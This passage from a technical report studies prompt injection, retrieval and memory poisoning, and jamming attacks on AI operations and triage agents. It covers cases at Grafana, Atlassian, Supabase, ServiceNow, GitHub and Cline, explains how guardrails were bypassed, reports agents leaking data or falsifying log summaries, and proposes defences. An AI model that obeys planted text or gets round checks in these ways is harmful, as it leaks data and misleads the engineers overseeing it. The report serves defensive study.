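LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* shows that text planted in a log can also make a model misreport facts that the attacker could not change in the log itself. The company's SpiderLabs team gave unnamed models log entries from a web server, a remote login service and a Windows computer. In all three cases, the planted text made the model report a false network address for the sender. In the Windows case, the model also replaced the machine's name with the name of a payroll workstation and recommended investigating the false address. An analyst might then search an uncompromised payroll computer while the real attack continued elsewhere.

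The logs in these tests still contained the correct address, which the server records itself. The summary lost it because the model rewrote trustworthy and untrustworthy fields together. An owner can prevent this particular error by having an ordinary program copy the time, address and machine name from the record into the summary, so that the model writes only the explanation.

These are single demonstrations without success rates. LevelBlue also claims that attackers can hide an attack altogether. Its examples don't show this, but the tests by Pandey and Bhujang support it.

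### Dashboard assistants and screenshots

Grafana, a widely used dashboard tool, includes an AI assistant. In April 2026 Noma Security disclosed an attack on Grafana called GrafanaGhost. According to Noma's account, reported in CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace*, planted instructions make the assistant load an image from the attacker's server, and the image request carries the company's data. Grafana has a check that should block outside images, but a specially written address could get past it.

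Noma says the attack needs no action by a user, but Grafana Labs disputes this. Its security chief, Joe McManus, told CyberScoop that a user would have to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow malicious instructions in the logs, even after it had pointed them out. In SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost*, he says there was "no reasonable way to trigger an exploit", but acknowledges that the report revealed a problem with the image renderer, which the company patched. Grafana Labs found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw. Either way, the attack steals data and leaves the charts unchanged, so it supports blocking the assistant's outgoing requests more than it shows that attackers can falsify a dashboard.

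An agent that reads a dashboard as a screenshot can also be attacked through the image. *SnapGuard* (2026) describes attacks on web agents that work only from screenshots, in which the attacker puts visible instructions on the page or alters its pixels. *MIRAGE* (2026) lists related work in which pop-ups trick such agents into clicking the attacker's buttons. Both papers are about web agents, but a dashboard can expose an agent in a similar way. For example, a panel of the most frequent error messages could put a visitor's words in the screenshot.

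*Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) points out that a model can take a wrong action without following a planted command if it misperceives the condition that would justify the action. For example, an agent that misreads a flat line on a chart as a rising one might add servers unprompted. Operations agents can usually avoid this by requesting the numbers behind the chart, although those numbers may also be misleading.

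### Comparing signals that should agree

Many of these attacks distort one view of the system and leave others intact. The main defence is to work out the same fact from several sources, measure how much they disagree, and reduce the agent's authority when the disagreement is unusually large.

The shop's agent has to decide whether a rush of customers is slowing checkout, so it needs the number of attempted orders per minute. It can get this from a metric that customers' browsers report, from traces of requests passing through the web server, and from the checkout service's logs. A simple measure of their disagreement is

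D = (largest estimate − smallest estimate) / median estimate

To set a limit, the shop calculates D for 1,000 past ten-minute periods with no known tampering and picks the value that only ten of them exceeded, say 0.15. Whenever D exceeds this limit, the agent loses its write tools and shows the engineer the conflicting figures.

Now take the original incident, in which the new release leaks connections and customers attempt about 60 orders a minute. Someone copies the public key for browser reports and submits 120 false orders a minute, hoping that the agent will blame demand and raise the connection limit. The result depends on how the shop collects its data:

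| Source | Ordinary day | Separate sources, one forged | One shared source, forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | 62 | 180 | 180 |
| Traces | 60 | 63 | 180 |
| Logs | 58 | 60 | 180 |
| D | 0.07 | 1.90 | 0 |

If the sources are separate, the false orders reach only the metric. D is far above its limit, so the agent can't raise the connection limit, and the engineer sees that two of the three sources show no rush.

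The last column shows the case where the shop has simplified its monitoring, so that browsers send every order event to one collector. This program counts the events for the metric, writes the logs and assembles the traces, so the false orders appear in all three. D is zero, and the agent keeps its write tools. The metric, logs and traces appear to be independent evidence that demand is the cause, so the agent raises the connection limit and overloads the shared database.

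A separate count of new orders in the database would have exposed the forgery. With that count at 60, D would be (180 − 60) / 180, or 0.67. The shop could also have found the problem in advance. Separate sources normally differ a little, as they do on the ordinary day, so a D of exactly zero week after week suggests that the counts come from the same source. A more direct test is to submit one false order through the browser key and see which counts rise.

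The check can also raise a false alarm. When checkout hangs, customers press the payment button again. If the browser metric counts every press and the service counts each order once, the two counts will differ most during a real incident, even if nobody has tampered with them. A limit based only on quiet days would then take away the agent's tools just when the engineer needs them, so the shop should include past incidents in its sample.

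As under Biba's low-water mark policy, an attacker can disable the agent's write tools at any time, in this case by forging one source. This is usually the better failure. At the shop, it delays a repair until the engineer does it by hand, whereas a wrong change to the database's load could harm several services. But the on-call engineer must be able to work without the agent.

### Evidence from a live network

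*CrossCheck* (2026) tested this kind of comparison on a large network that carries traffic between distant sites. A program called a controller chooses the network's routes using reports of expected traffic. *CrossCheck* compares those reports with separate counters on the network's connections, since the two totals should match. Running alongside the live system, it caught one invalid input and raised no false alarms on healthy ones. In simulations, it caught up to 100% of errors larger than 5% in the expected traffic, and it tolerated disturbances in up to 30% of the telemetry.

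This is encouraging evidence that a well-chosen comparison can work in production without overwhelming staff with alarms, but it includes only one invalid input, and the controller is an ordinary program rather than an AI agent. The same method should work for a count of orders, but it is harder to apply to a diagnosis such as "the release is incompatible with the database", which can't be expressed as a single number.

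An owner also has to check that the agent becomes more cautious when signals are missing or conflict. Bilal and colleagues propose a score for this:

StopScore = P(stop | insufficient evidence) − P(stop | sufficient evidence)

In an invented example from Bilal and colleagues, an agent investigates 100 recorded incidents, half of them with one type of signal removed. It stops or asks for help in 42 of the 50 incomplete cases and 6 of the 50 complete ones. Its score is the difference between the two rates, 0.84 − 0.12 = 0.72. An agent that always stops or never stops scores zero. Bilal and colleagues add that if an agent acts more independently when signals are missing or contradictory, the test is probably too lenient.

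### What happens when a channel is forged or silenced

The most detailed measurements come from a related task, reconstructing an intruder's steps from damaged logs. *HunterAgent* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, to propose the missing steps and a fixed program to check each one against records the intruder had not damaged. The system was supposed to stop when the evidence ran out instead of inventing steps.

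The figures below come from a public set of attacks on Windows computers. Precision is the share of reconstructed steps that really happened, and recall is the share of real steps that the system found. An impossible path contains a step that the operating system would not allow, such as a program running before it has been saved to disk.

| Condition | Precision | Recall | Impossible paths | Stopped for lack of evidence |
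|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of logs missing | 93.1% | 88.4% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| 30% missing (baseline for the attacks below) | 90.4% | 81.5% | 7.0% | 15.3% |
| 70% missing | 84.0% | 27.3% | 12.4% | 95.7% |
| False network records added | 81.7% | 80.4% | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Half of one channel's process records dropped | 80.8% | 47.2% | 14.7% | 68.5% |
| False network records, and 30% of process records dropped | 76.1% | 60.4% | 18.4% | 49.2% |

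Forged records and missing records cause different problems. When process records disappeared, the system found fewer steps and stopped much more often, so an analyst would at least know that evidence was missing. When the attacker added false network records equal to 5% of a day's volume, precision fell by 8.7 percentage points, but the system stopped hardly more often because the false records supported its false steps. An operations agent therefore needs a separate check for contradictions as well as a rule about missing telemetry.

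Zhao and colleagues write that dropping records lowers recall without increasing impossible paths. But their figures show that the share of impossible paths doubles when half the records are dropped, so the system's caution limited the damage but did not prevent it.

In the tests, at least one independent channel stays outside the attacker's control, so they don't cover a case like the shop's single collector. They also concern intrusion analysis, where a computer's process and file records allow much stricter checks than most evidence about a slow website does. The percentages probably won't apply to the shop.

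The comparison between designs is probably more useful. At the same baseline, a ReAct agent with equivalent search tools but no fixed checker reached a precision of 46.0%, and 62.3% of its paths were impossible. Zhao and colleagues' full system reached 90.4%, but precision fell to 64.3% when the language model criticised its own proposals in place of the fixed program. The shop should therefore have ordinary code calculate D and withdraw the write tools, because an agent that has accepted a false explanation is a poor judge of whether the evidence supports it.

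## Tickets, issues and chat: requests whose authors the agent cannot judge

Planted text is harder to spot in a ticket than in a log. A request to roll back a release looks out of place in a web server's log, so a filter can treat it as a warning sign. A filter can't do that with tickets, because people open them to ask for things, and an agent that ignored every request would be no use to a support desk.

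A ticket can also start the agent, and the customer's text is then the first thing the agent reads. Issues, the bug reports and feature requests that people post on public code repositories, can start an agent too. Anyone with a free GitHub account can open one, and some projects now run agents that sort new issues as they arrive. Chat is less exposed, since outsiders usually can't post in a company's incident channel, but staff may paste outsiders' words into it.

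### A symptom, a cause and a request

Suppose a customer writes to the shop at 14:25. Payment has hung since 14:20, the customer reports, the new version must be clashing with the database, and the shop should go back to an older version. How much trust each statement deserves depends on what it is and who wrote it:

| Part of the ticket | From a customer | From an engineer who maintains checkout |
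|---|---|---|
| Symptom: payment has hung since 14:20 | First-hand knowledge, worth checking against the logs | First-hand knowledge, probably more precise |
| Cause: the new version clashes with the database | A guess, since customers can't see the database | An informed hypothesis that still needs a test |
| Request: restore an older version | No authority over releases | Authority to ask, subject to the shop's gates |

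Customers know best what happened on their own screens, and investigating a false report wastes only the time spent on it. One ticket is therefore enough reason for the agent to investigate, but not to change anything. Ten matching tickets are better evidence, provided they don't all come from one person using ten accounts.

The customer's theory deserves very little weight, and it can mislead the agent even when the agent checks it. The agent will find a slow checkout and a recent release whether or not the theory is right, and both will seem to confirm it. The shop could ask for the page, the time and the error in separate fields, and show the agent only those until it has formed its own hypotheses from telemetry. The fields would need tight limits, such as a list of pages to choose from, because people can type a theory into any free-text field.

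Whether the agent should act on a request depends on its author's authority. A customer may cancel their own order but has no say over releases, even if a rollback is the right repair.

### How a customer's words reach the write tools

Now suppose the shop has added a triage agent to its support desk that can label tickets and write internal notes but can't touch live systems. The person who sent the 14:25 ticket knows that the older version they are asking for has a security hole.

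| Step | What happens | Who appears to be the author | Permissions behind the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | The customer submits the ticket | The customer | Open and read their own tickets |
| Triage | The triage agent labels it "checkout, urgent" | The customer | Label tickets, write notes |
| Enrichment | The triage agent looks up recent releases and writes a summary | The triage agent | Label tickets, write notes |
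| Hand-over | The operations agent receives the summary as its task | The triage agent | Restart, roll back, edit configuration |
| Action | The operations agent rolls checkout back to the older version | The operations agent | Restart, roll back, edit configuration |

The summary might read "checkout slow since 14:20, release at 14:00, version conflict with the database, restore the older version." The release time comes from the shop's own records and the version conflict from a stranger, but the wording doesn't distinguish between the two sources, and the summary no longer includes the customer's name.

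After the hand-over, the customer's low privilege no longer limits what the text can do. Until then, the text could at worst cause a wrong label or a misleading note. Now an agent with three write tools acts on it. Even if the shop checks permissions before the rollback, the check passes because the operations agent is allowed to roll back checkout.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a definition that helps to locate the error. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a subject and a resource. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent accesses a target on a user's behalf and

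(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R

In the paper's example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries, and the agent fetches them from a database that the employee isn't allowed to open. The test treats the authenticated person who started the task as the user, so it catches the employee's request but misses an attack made through a ticket. If the on-call engineer asks the agent to look into the ticket, the engineer counts as the user. Engineers are allowed to roll back checkout, so the test finds nothing wrong. To detect the attack, the shop has to treat the ticket's author as the user, which it can do only if the summary includes the author's name.

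An ordinary program can preserve the author's name by attaching it, along with the ticket's original text, to everything the triage agent derives from the ticket. The whole summary should carry the label of its least trusted source, the customer, as with Biba's integrity levels. The operations agent can still act on the problem, but the justification for any change has to come from the shop's own systems (the section on trust boundaries covers the rules).

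### Support desks at Atlassian, Supabase and ServiceNow

Security companies demonstrated this loss of privilege on three widely used products in 2025. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, describe an attack on Jira Service Management, Atlassian's support desk. The three work for Cato Networks, which sells controls on the use of AI tools. In the attack, an outsider with no access to the company's AI assistant files a ticket containing planted instructions through its support portal. A support engineer later has the assistant process the ticket through an MCP connection to Atlassian's systems. The assistant follows the instructions with the engineer's permissions and writes internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

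Waizel and colleagues present the risk as a general pattern, not one vendor's fault. In a note to customers, Atlassian warns that letting agents act for people through MCP carries "inherent risks", including prompt injection.

The Supabase case shows more clearly why the choice of account matters. Supabase hosts databases, and its customers can set rules on which rows each user may see. Willison (2025) summarises a demonstration by the security company General Analysis, in which a developer asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest support tickets. The agent connects to the database with an account that bypasses these rules. An attacker has planted text in one ticket, and the agent copies private data into a field the attacker can see.

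Pomerium, which sells access controls, describes the permissions involved. The customer could only create their own tickets and messages. Support staff could read and answer tickets but could not access the sensitive tables. The developer's agent could run any query on any table. The ticket would probably have been harmless if the agent had used the support role, which was enough to list tickets.

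Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) states that no customer has reported such a leak and that the row rules remain in force. It also concedes that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges, so the rules did not protect the people whose data was in those tables. Supabase had wrapped query results in warnings to the model and tried using a second model to spot dangerous content. Both measures reduced the risk but did not remove it.

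Supabase now recommends read-only mode by default, which would have stopped the agent from writing to the ticket. Its other main advice is to keep agents away from production data. That is sound for people writing new software, but the shop cannot follow it because its agent exists to investigate production.

The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that the attack passed through two agents in ServiceNow's software for IT support desks. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells monitoring for such agents, set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, one that sorts incident tickets and one that reads and changes records. He set them up so that only an administrator could use them, then created an ordinary user who could open tickets but not read other people's.

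From that account, Costello filed a ticket asking any agent that read it to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into his own, and to find another agent if it couldn't do this itself. When the administrator had an agent sort the ticket, that agent recruited the record agent, and the ordinary user could then read the restricted contents in their own ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email record contents.

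The attack works because ServiceNow's agents, unless configured otherwise, run with the privileges of whoever started the conversation, not those of whoever wrote the text. Default settings also put agents that share a channel into one team and let them find each other. Costello told The Hacker News that this isn't a bug in the AI. ServiceNow confirmed that it intended the behaviour and clarified its documentation.

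AppOmni recommends giving each team of agents a single task and requiring a person to approve changes to records. Costello writes that the attacks succeed only when tools run without supervision. This seems too optimistic, because an administrator may well approve a proposal to update a ticket's description. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agents, classes the finding as "risk research, not an incident report".

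In all three demonstrations, the data left through the ticket. Attackers can read their own tickets, so blocking the agent's outgoing internet connections would not stop the leak. Bilal and colleagues sensibly list ticketing actions among the privileged tools, along with restarts. The shop could let its agent write only internal notes on a customer's ticket and have a person send the reply.

### Issues on GitHub: a demonstration and a real attack

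Issues on a public repository have the same weakness, and more people can see any leak. *GitLost*, by Levi of Noma Security, describes a demonstration from July 2026 against GitHub Agentic Workflows, a service that runs an AI agent in response to repository events. The agent could read an organisation's private repositories and comment on public issues. Levi's team opened an issue disguised as a request from a sales executive. When a GitHub automation assigned the issue, the agent started and posted a file from a private repository as a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi tried variations until a small change in wording got past them.

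The leaked file belonged to Noma. In *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, Cross (2026) found no confirmed use of the method by real attackers as of September.

Cline, a coding assistant with millions of installations, was attacked in February 2026. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company began using Claude on 21 December 2025 to sort new issues. Any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent had a shell. On GitHub, it could read the code and write to issues but not change the code. However, it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the program that published Cline's nightly releases. Anyone who got Claude to run a command could plant files in the cache, and the release program would later run them with access to the keys for publishing Cline.

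The security researcher Adnan Khan found that the software inserted each issue's title directly into Claude's prompt. In a copy of the repository, Claude ran the command he had planted in every test. Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, and he recounts in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) that he tried several more times to reach the company before going public on 9 February.

Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes of the disclosure and started replacing its keys, but deleted the wrong key for npm, where developers download JavaScript packages. On 17 February someone used the surviving key to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. That version stayed available for about eight hours. The figure of about 4,000 in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) counts downloads, not machines. OpenClaw is a legitimate program,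 and Cline found no sign that anyone had taken users' data.

The unauthorised release certainly happened, but only the attacker's probable way in is known. Khan saw signs of cache poisoning from 31 January onwards and called the issue-sorting agent the most obvious path, but could not confirm it. The AI Incident Database also lists the attacker as having "reportedly" exploited prompt injection.

Cline now says that giving a model a shell while it reads untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Any future automation of this kind will have read-only access and no shell, and the release programs no longer use the cache. The lesson for the shop is that the owner of its triage agent has to know which other programs read the places where the agent can write, as well as the agent's own permissions.

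### How often people try it

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text aimed at AI agents. GitHub doesn't display some parts of a post, mainly HTML comments, so an agent that fetches the raw text receives content that a maintainer reading the page doesn't see.

The researchers found 43 attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items. Of these, 39 were in issues, and 24 targeted an agent that the project runs, usually the one that sorts issues. The most common aim was to steal secrets such as access keys. Nine attacks named the agent's real tools or output fields, so their writers had studied the project's set-up. One of these nine looked like an ordinary bug report to Google's Gemini CLI project, but it contained hidden instructions for the agent that looks for duplicate issues to copy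 an access key to a place where later steps might reveal it.

These are attempted attacks, so their number is a poor measure of damage. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None succeeded after they removed the HTML comments. Small, fast models are a natural choice for sorting tickets because they are cheap, so it is well worth removing hidden text before the agent reads an issue.

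Removing hidden text does nothing about text in plain view. Khan planted his text in an issue's title, and Levi's request was in ordinary English. The census left out both kinds, so the true number of attempts must be higher. But the census may also overstate the number of attackers, because a single account filed the same bait issue in eleven repositories and some of the other attempts may be researchers' probes.

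Some agents make it easier for attackers to practise, as Tenet did. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes a public issue assistant that gave detailed feedback in its comments even when an attack failed.

Nakibly and Babo found that two thirds of the 2,281 hidden texts they confirmed were notes a project uses to coordinate its own agents, for example to claim a task or hand it over. Across ten projects, 47 of these notes recorded an approval or a bypassed check. Anyone who can comment can imitate such a note, so an agent that looks for it without checking which account posted it would accept a stranger's approval.

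For now, attackers seem to gain more from the same entry point by targeting ordinary scripts than by targeting AI agents. Owen (2026), in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*, relays a report of at least 83 malicious posts to 61 repositories, most of them made within 43 minutes on 1 September 2026. The posts targeted automation that pastes their text straight into shell code without using a language model. In two cases, researchers found evidence that the commands ran.

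### A customer's note in a failed test

Customers' words can also reach an agent through records other than tickets, such as the failed software test mentioned in the section on attackers. Mikhalev ran that experiment between 8 and 29 November 2026 with a small orders page where customers could leave delivery notes. The page was supposed to cut each note to 40 characters. When the test of this rule failed on a 407-character note, Cypress printed the whole note in its failure message.

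The note began as a delivery instruction and then switched to instructions for the AI assistant. It described the failure as a known random one to be left out of the summary. It also contained instructions to send the details to an outside address, use a shell, and start the summary with an alert to the whole chat channel and a link containing data from the test run.

One model acted on the note in 156 of 165 triages, and the other two did so in 12 and 9. A team that switched models to save money could therefore raise its risk more than tenfold without changing anything else. The two more resistant models still copied the note into nearly every summary they wrote. At the shop, this would pass the planted text to the operations agent, which might be less resistant.

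None of the attempts got past the limits around the agent. The agent held no credentials for Cypress, for the chat service Slack or for the servers. It could read the test results by only one route, and it could post only once, through a separate program called the notifier. Mikhalev rejected filtering the input, arguing that a filter strict enough to work would remove the error details the agent needs.

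A model needs no credentials to leave a failure out of its summary, and the omission could get a blocked release approved. Mikhalev's rule is that the notifier writes the facts, so the list of failed tests doesn't have to depend on what the model includes.

Each triage starts only after a signed event from the test service, so an outsider can't start one with a forged message. But the signature doesn't show who wrote the text inside the event, and here the length of a customer's note caused the failure that started the agent. The experiment used one note on a demonstration system, so it is good evidence for limiting an agent's credentials but doesn't show how well those limits would work against an attacker who keeps adapting.

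### Restricting who may file

Letting only trusted people file tickets would stop some of these attacks. Cline had explicitly opened its agent to users without write access to the repository. If it had excluded them, a stranger's issue would not have started Claude. But this restriction has a serious drawback, because the shop learns about many faults from its customers, and public software projects depend on strangers' bug reports.

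A milder rule lets anyone file a ticket but requires a staff member to approve it before an agent reads it. That person has to see the raw text, or hidden instructions will get through. They also have to make the decision personally. In Levi's demonstration, the agent started only after an issue was assigned to someone, but an automation assigned it.

Both rules check the account that files the ticket, but someone else may have written the text. In the simplest case, the text comes from a forwarded email. Willison explains in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* that support emails to the help-desk service Zendesk often become Jira tickets automatically. A stranger then needs only the support address to get text into a ticket. According to Snyk (2025), Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs demonstrated an attack through such tickets in August 2025. The planted text told a coding agent to search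 for secret keys, under the pretence of hunting for a bug, and to send what it found to a website.

Staff and programs also copy customers' words into records posted under their own accounts. Nakibly and Babo found a small game on the chat service Discord whose bot files players' feature requests as GitHub issues, which a coding agent then implements. One player asked for a command that would also secretly award that player a million points. The owner's bot filed the issue, so a rule based on the filing account would have let it through. An engineer who pastes a customer's complaint into the incident channel creates the same problem by hand.

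Finally, an attacker may control an approved account. Waizel and colleagues imagine an attacker who takes over the email of a business partner with permission to request new features. The partner's ticket contains planted text that takes effect when a product manager uses an AI assistant to reply. The assistant comments on every open ticket with a link to a fake internal page, and an employee who opens the page the next day infects their computer. This is only a scenario, but Costello's ServiceNow attack also started from a valid account. Restricting who may file tickets would not have stopped either attack.

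## Runbooks, postmortems and the agent's memory: corrupting or blocking stored knowledge

A false claim in a ticket usually stops mattering when someone closes the ticket. But if an engineer copies the claim into a postmortem, or the agent saves it as a lesson, it can reappear in every similar incident for years, alongside documents written by the organisation's own staff.

### How an agent finds a runbook

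A large company may have thousands of pages of runbooks and postmortems, too many for a model to read during an incident. Many agents therefore use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software picks a few relevant passages and adds them to the model's context:

1. Software splits each document into passages, often a few paragraphs long.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The vectors go into an index.
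3. During an incident the agent writes a query, which also becomes a vector.
4. The software ranks the passages by their similarity to the query and gives the model the top few, often five.

For a query Q and a passage T, the score is

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

where f_Q and f_T are the embedding models for queries and passages, and Sim measures how close two vectors are.

Suppose the shop's agent searches for "checkout slow, database timeouts after release" and takes the top two passages. The checkout runbook scores 0.81, last year's postmortem 0.74 and a page about the stock service 0.52, so the agent reads the runbook and the postmortem. If someone adds a page that repeats the query's wording and scores 0.90, the postmortem drops out. The score measures only how closely a passage matches the query's subject, not whether the passage is true, how old it is or who wrote it.

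### Why internal documents deserve only partial trust

Bilal and colleagues class runbooks and postmortems as semi-trusted. They rank above tickets and chat, but can still be "stale or poisonable".

The shop's runbook went stale when the system changed. Its second step is to raise the connection limit from 100 to 300 if connections run out. This was good advice when checkout was the only service using its database, but last spring the shop moved the stock and delivery services onto the same database, and nobody updated the page.

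Many people, including contractors, can also edit these pages, and an edit can spread to systems that copy them. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) studies a model that makes mission decisions from a base of rules. It lists untrusted operators, the supply chain and compromised synchronisation with an upstream source as ways to attack that base. An agent that regularly imports a company wiki is exposed to the last of these.

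Honest authors also quote tickets and log lines in their postmortems. When the software splits a postmortem into passages, "a customer claimed that" can end up in one passage and the claim itself in the next. The agent may then retrieve only the claim, which looks like the shop's own finding.

### Poisoning: a document that ranks high and misleads

Poisoning means planting or altering a document so that the model gives the answer an attacker wants. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out the two conditions for success. The retriever has to select the text for the target question, and the text has to lead the model to the false answer.

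Their attacker could not read the collection or query the model. To meet the retrieval condition, each planted text began with the question itself. To meet the other condition, GPT-4 wrote a short passage supporting the false answer, and the program checked that the passage misled a model on its own. The team planted five such texts for each of 100 questions per collection:

| Collection | Genuine texts | Attack success rate with PaLM 2 |
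|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 97% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 99% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8,841,823 | 91% |

On the first collection, texts that contained only the question reached the model but produced the false answer just 3% of the time. False passages without the question produced it 69% of the time, and the rate was no higher because the retriever missed about half of them.

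These results come from models that are long out of date, and the size of the collections makes the attack look harder than it was. The system gave the model five passages per question, and the attacker had planted five. On Natural Questions, about 96% of the passages it received came from the attacker. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objects that the method works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among the retrieved passages.

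The attackers in *PoisonedRAG* could only add texts, but an insider at the shop, such as a contractor with access to the wiki, can rewrite the only runbook for slow checkout. The agent then has no correct version to find, so one false document is enough. One document can also be enough in a commercial product. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) describes a Zenity Labs demonstration in which a single crafted document made Microsoft 365 Copilot confidently repeat false facts, but it gives no success rate.

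### Which false claims do newer models believe?

The test closest to a poisoned runbook comes from security research. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) gave an agent 8,651 write-ups on how to find and exploit software flaws, then added one for the task at hand that made a false technical claim. The added write-up contained no commands to the model, so it was misleading evidence rather than prompt injection. The attack counted as a success if the agent's plan depended on a claim found only in that write-up.

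Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about three famous vulnerabilities, including Log4Shell, but accepted false claims about seven of the eight vulnerabilities that became public after its training data ended. In a separate comparison on hacking exercises, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro accepted nine out of nine false claims, and Claude accepted all five it faced. The agents had no correct write-up to check against in those exercises, so the exercise results are worst-case rates.

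Park and colleagues explain the pattern by what the agent could use to refute a claim. The right-hand column applies their three levels to the shop:

| What could refute the claim | What the models did | A false claim in the checkout runbook |
|---|---|---|
| Code or settings the agent can read | Almost always rejected it | The connection limit is already 500 |
| The model's general knowledge | Varied, and Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that Opus 4 had accepted | A database needs a restart after every rollback |
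| Only the behaviour of running software | Consistently accepted it | The payment library frees leaked connections once the limit passes 300 |

The fit is partly a product of the method, because the team assigned the real vulnerabilities to levels partly by looking at which claims the model had accepted. The boundary also depends on what the agent inspects. Claude accepted one false claim when the researchers supplied the write-up directly, but rejected it in a full run after finding code that contradicted it. None of the agents tried to check an exact software version or test how a program behaved.

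An operations agent should be able to do better because it can test many claims on a live system, for example by counting connections after a restart. The claim about the payment library is more dangerous because the obvious test, raising the limit, is itself the harmful change. The shop would have to test that claim on a copy of the system.

The most effective false write-ups were first-person accounts with invented measurements. They named the correct approach, then explained why it had supposedly failed. Honest postmortems read the same way, so a filter for suspicious style would be of little use. Each write-up took 30 to 60 minutes to produce.

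### Jamming: a document that stops the answer

Jamming means planting a document that makes the model refuse or stall, which reduces workflow availability. The experiment that introduced the method needed only one document per query, although Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* describes jamming as flooding the knowledge base.

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, added this "blocker" to the same kind of collections that *PoisonedRAG* used, one with 2.6 million documents and the other with 8.8 million. The blocker started with a copy of the target query. A program built the rest by changing one word or part of a word at a time, asking the system the question, and keeping whichever version brought the reply closest to a refusal. This took an average of 160 rounds of about 33 versions each, or roughly 5,000 questions.

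The retriever selected the blocker for its target query more than 97% of the time and never for other queries. Six open models then failed to answer 28% to 73% of the questions they had answered before, depending on the model and setting. A blocker made for one of these models worked on another at most 19% of the time. The team also built blockers directly against some commercial models, using ten questions. These blockers jammed GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash three times each and GPT-4o once.

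These models are also out of date, and ten questions are too few for a reliable rate. The more lasting finding may be that models with higher safety scores were easier to jam, since the attack exploits their readiness to refuse. A refusal is also harder to recognise as an attack than a wrong diagnosis, which an engineer can check against the charts, because a reply that the documents contain too little information looks like an ordinary gap in the wiki.

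A web visitor to the shop could hardly carry out this attack, because it requires knowing the agent's exact query and reading thousands of replies. An employee who can chat with the agent is better placed, especially if the agent builds its query from the alert's title and so uses the same words every time. A plainly written page might also work, such as one saying that the checkout runbook is suspended pending a security review. That would be closer to misleading evidence, and we can infer little about it from the results for optimised blockers.

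Jamming would probably harm the shop less than the percentages suggest, because the systems in the experiment had only documents to work from. The shop's agent can also read telemetry, so a blocked runbook should more often delay a diagnosis than prevent one.

### Memory: when the agent writes its own documents

Some agents save a record of each incident and search these records during the next one. The Kiro team's archive of past investigations suggests that this is useful, but it also means the agent adds to the documents it will later trust.

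Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, tested this on an agent that monitors network traffic. The agent keeps a history file of past attacks and uses it to decide how long to record traffic when something looks wrong. With a normal history, it chose a reasonable time, such as 34 seconds. After the researchers added 20 false entries about severe attacks, the agent concluded that the network was in great danger and recorded for much longer. The large files that resulted slowed detection and used up processor time and memory, which reduced the system's ability to respond.

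The researchers edited the history file by hand, so the test shows what a corrupted history can do but not how an outsider would corrupt it. They also used a prototype on one machine, and some of the agent's decisions followed fixed rules. The paper is inconsistent about the risk. It describes the attack as low-effort but gives knowledge base poisoning the lowest mark for exploitability. Its scoring multiplies likelihood, impact and exploitability, each rated from 1 to 3, and the attack scores 9 out of a possible 27. An exploitability of 3 would have put it level with resource exhaustion, the highest-ranked threat.

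*MemoryGraft* (2025) tests a more realistic attack route. An attacker puts a file, such as a project's README, where the agent will read it. When the agent runs code in the file, invented records of successful past work are added to its memory, and it retrieves them later during ordinary tasks. At the shop, the equivalent would be a false record of an older version of checkout fixing the same fault three times. But this route requires an agent that runs code from documents, which the shop's agent has no reason to do.

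The most informative measurements follow a planted text from its arrival to the agent's later behaviour. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, put one planted text into one tool result during an agent's first task, then let the agent work normally on up to 34 more. They repeated this with five memory systems, all using the model GPT-5.6-Luna:

| Memory system | Saved the text, at least in part | Retrieved it, share of later tasks | Did what the attacker wanted, share of later tasks | Runs affected at least once | Runs affected, text tuned to the memory system |
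|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% | 40% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% | 67% |

The design of the memory makes a large difference. Mem0 saves only the facts that a model extracts from a session, so it lost the planted text more often than the others. In one run the team inspected, Graphiti stored the text word for word, but its search returned short statements of fact that omitted it. Letta keeps some memories permanently in the context. Few of its runs were affected, but in those runs the planted text apparently influenced most of the later tasks.

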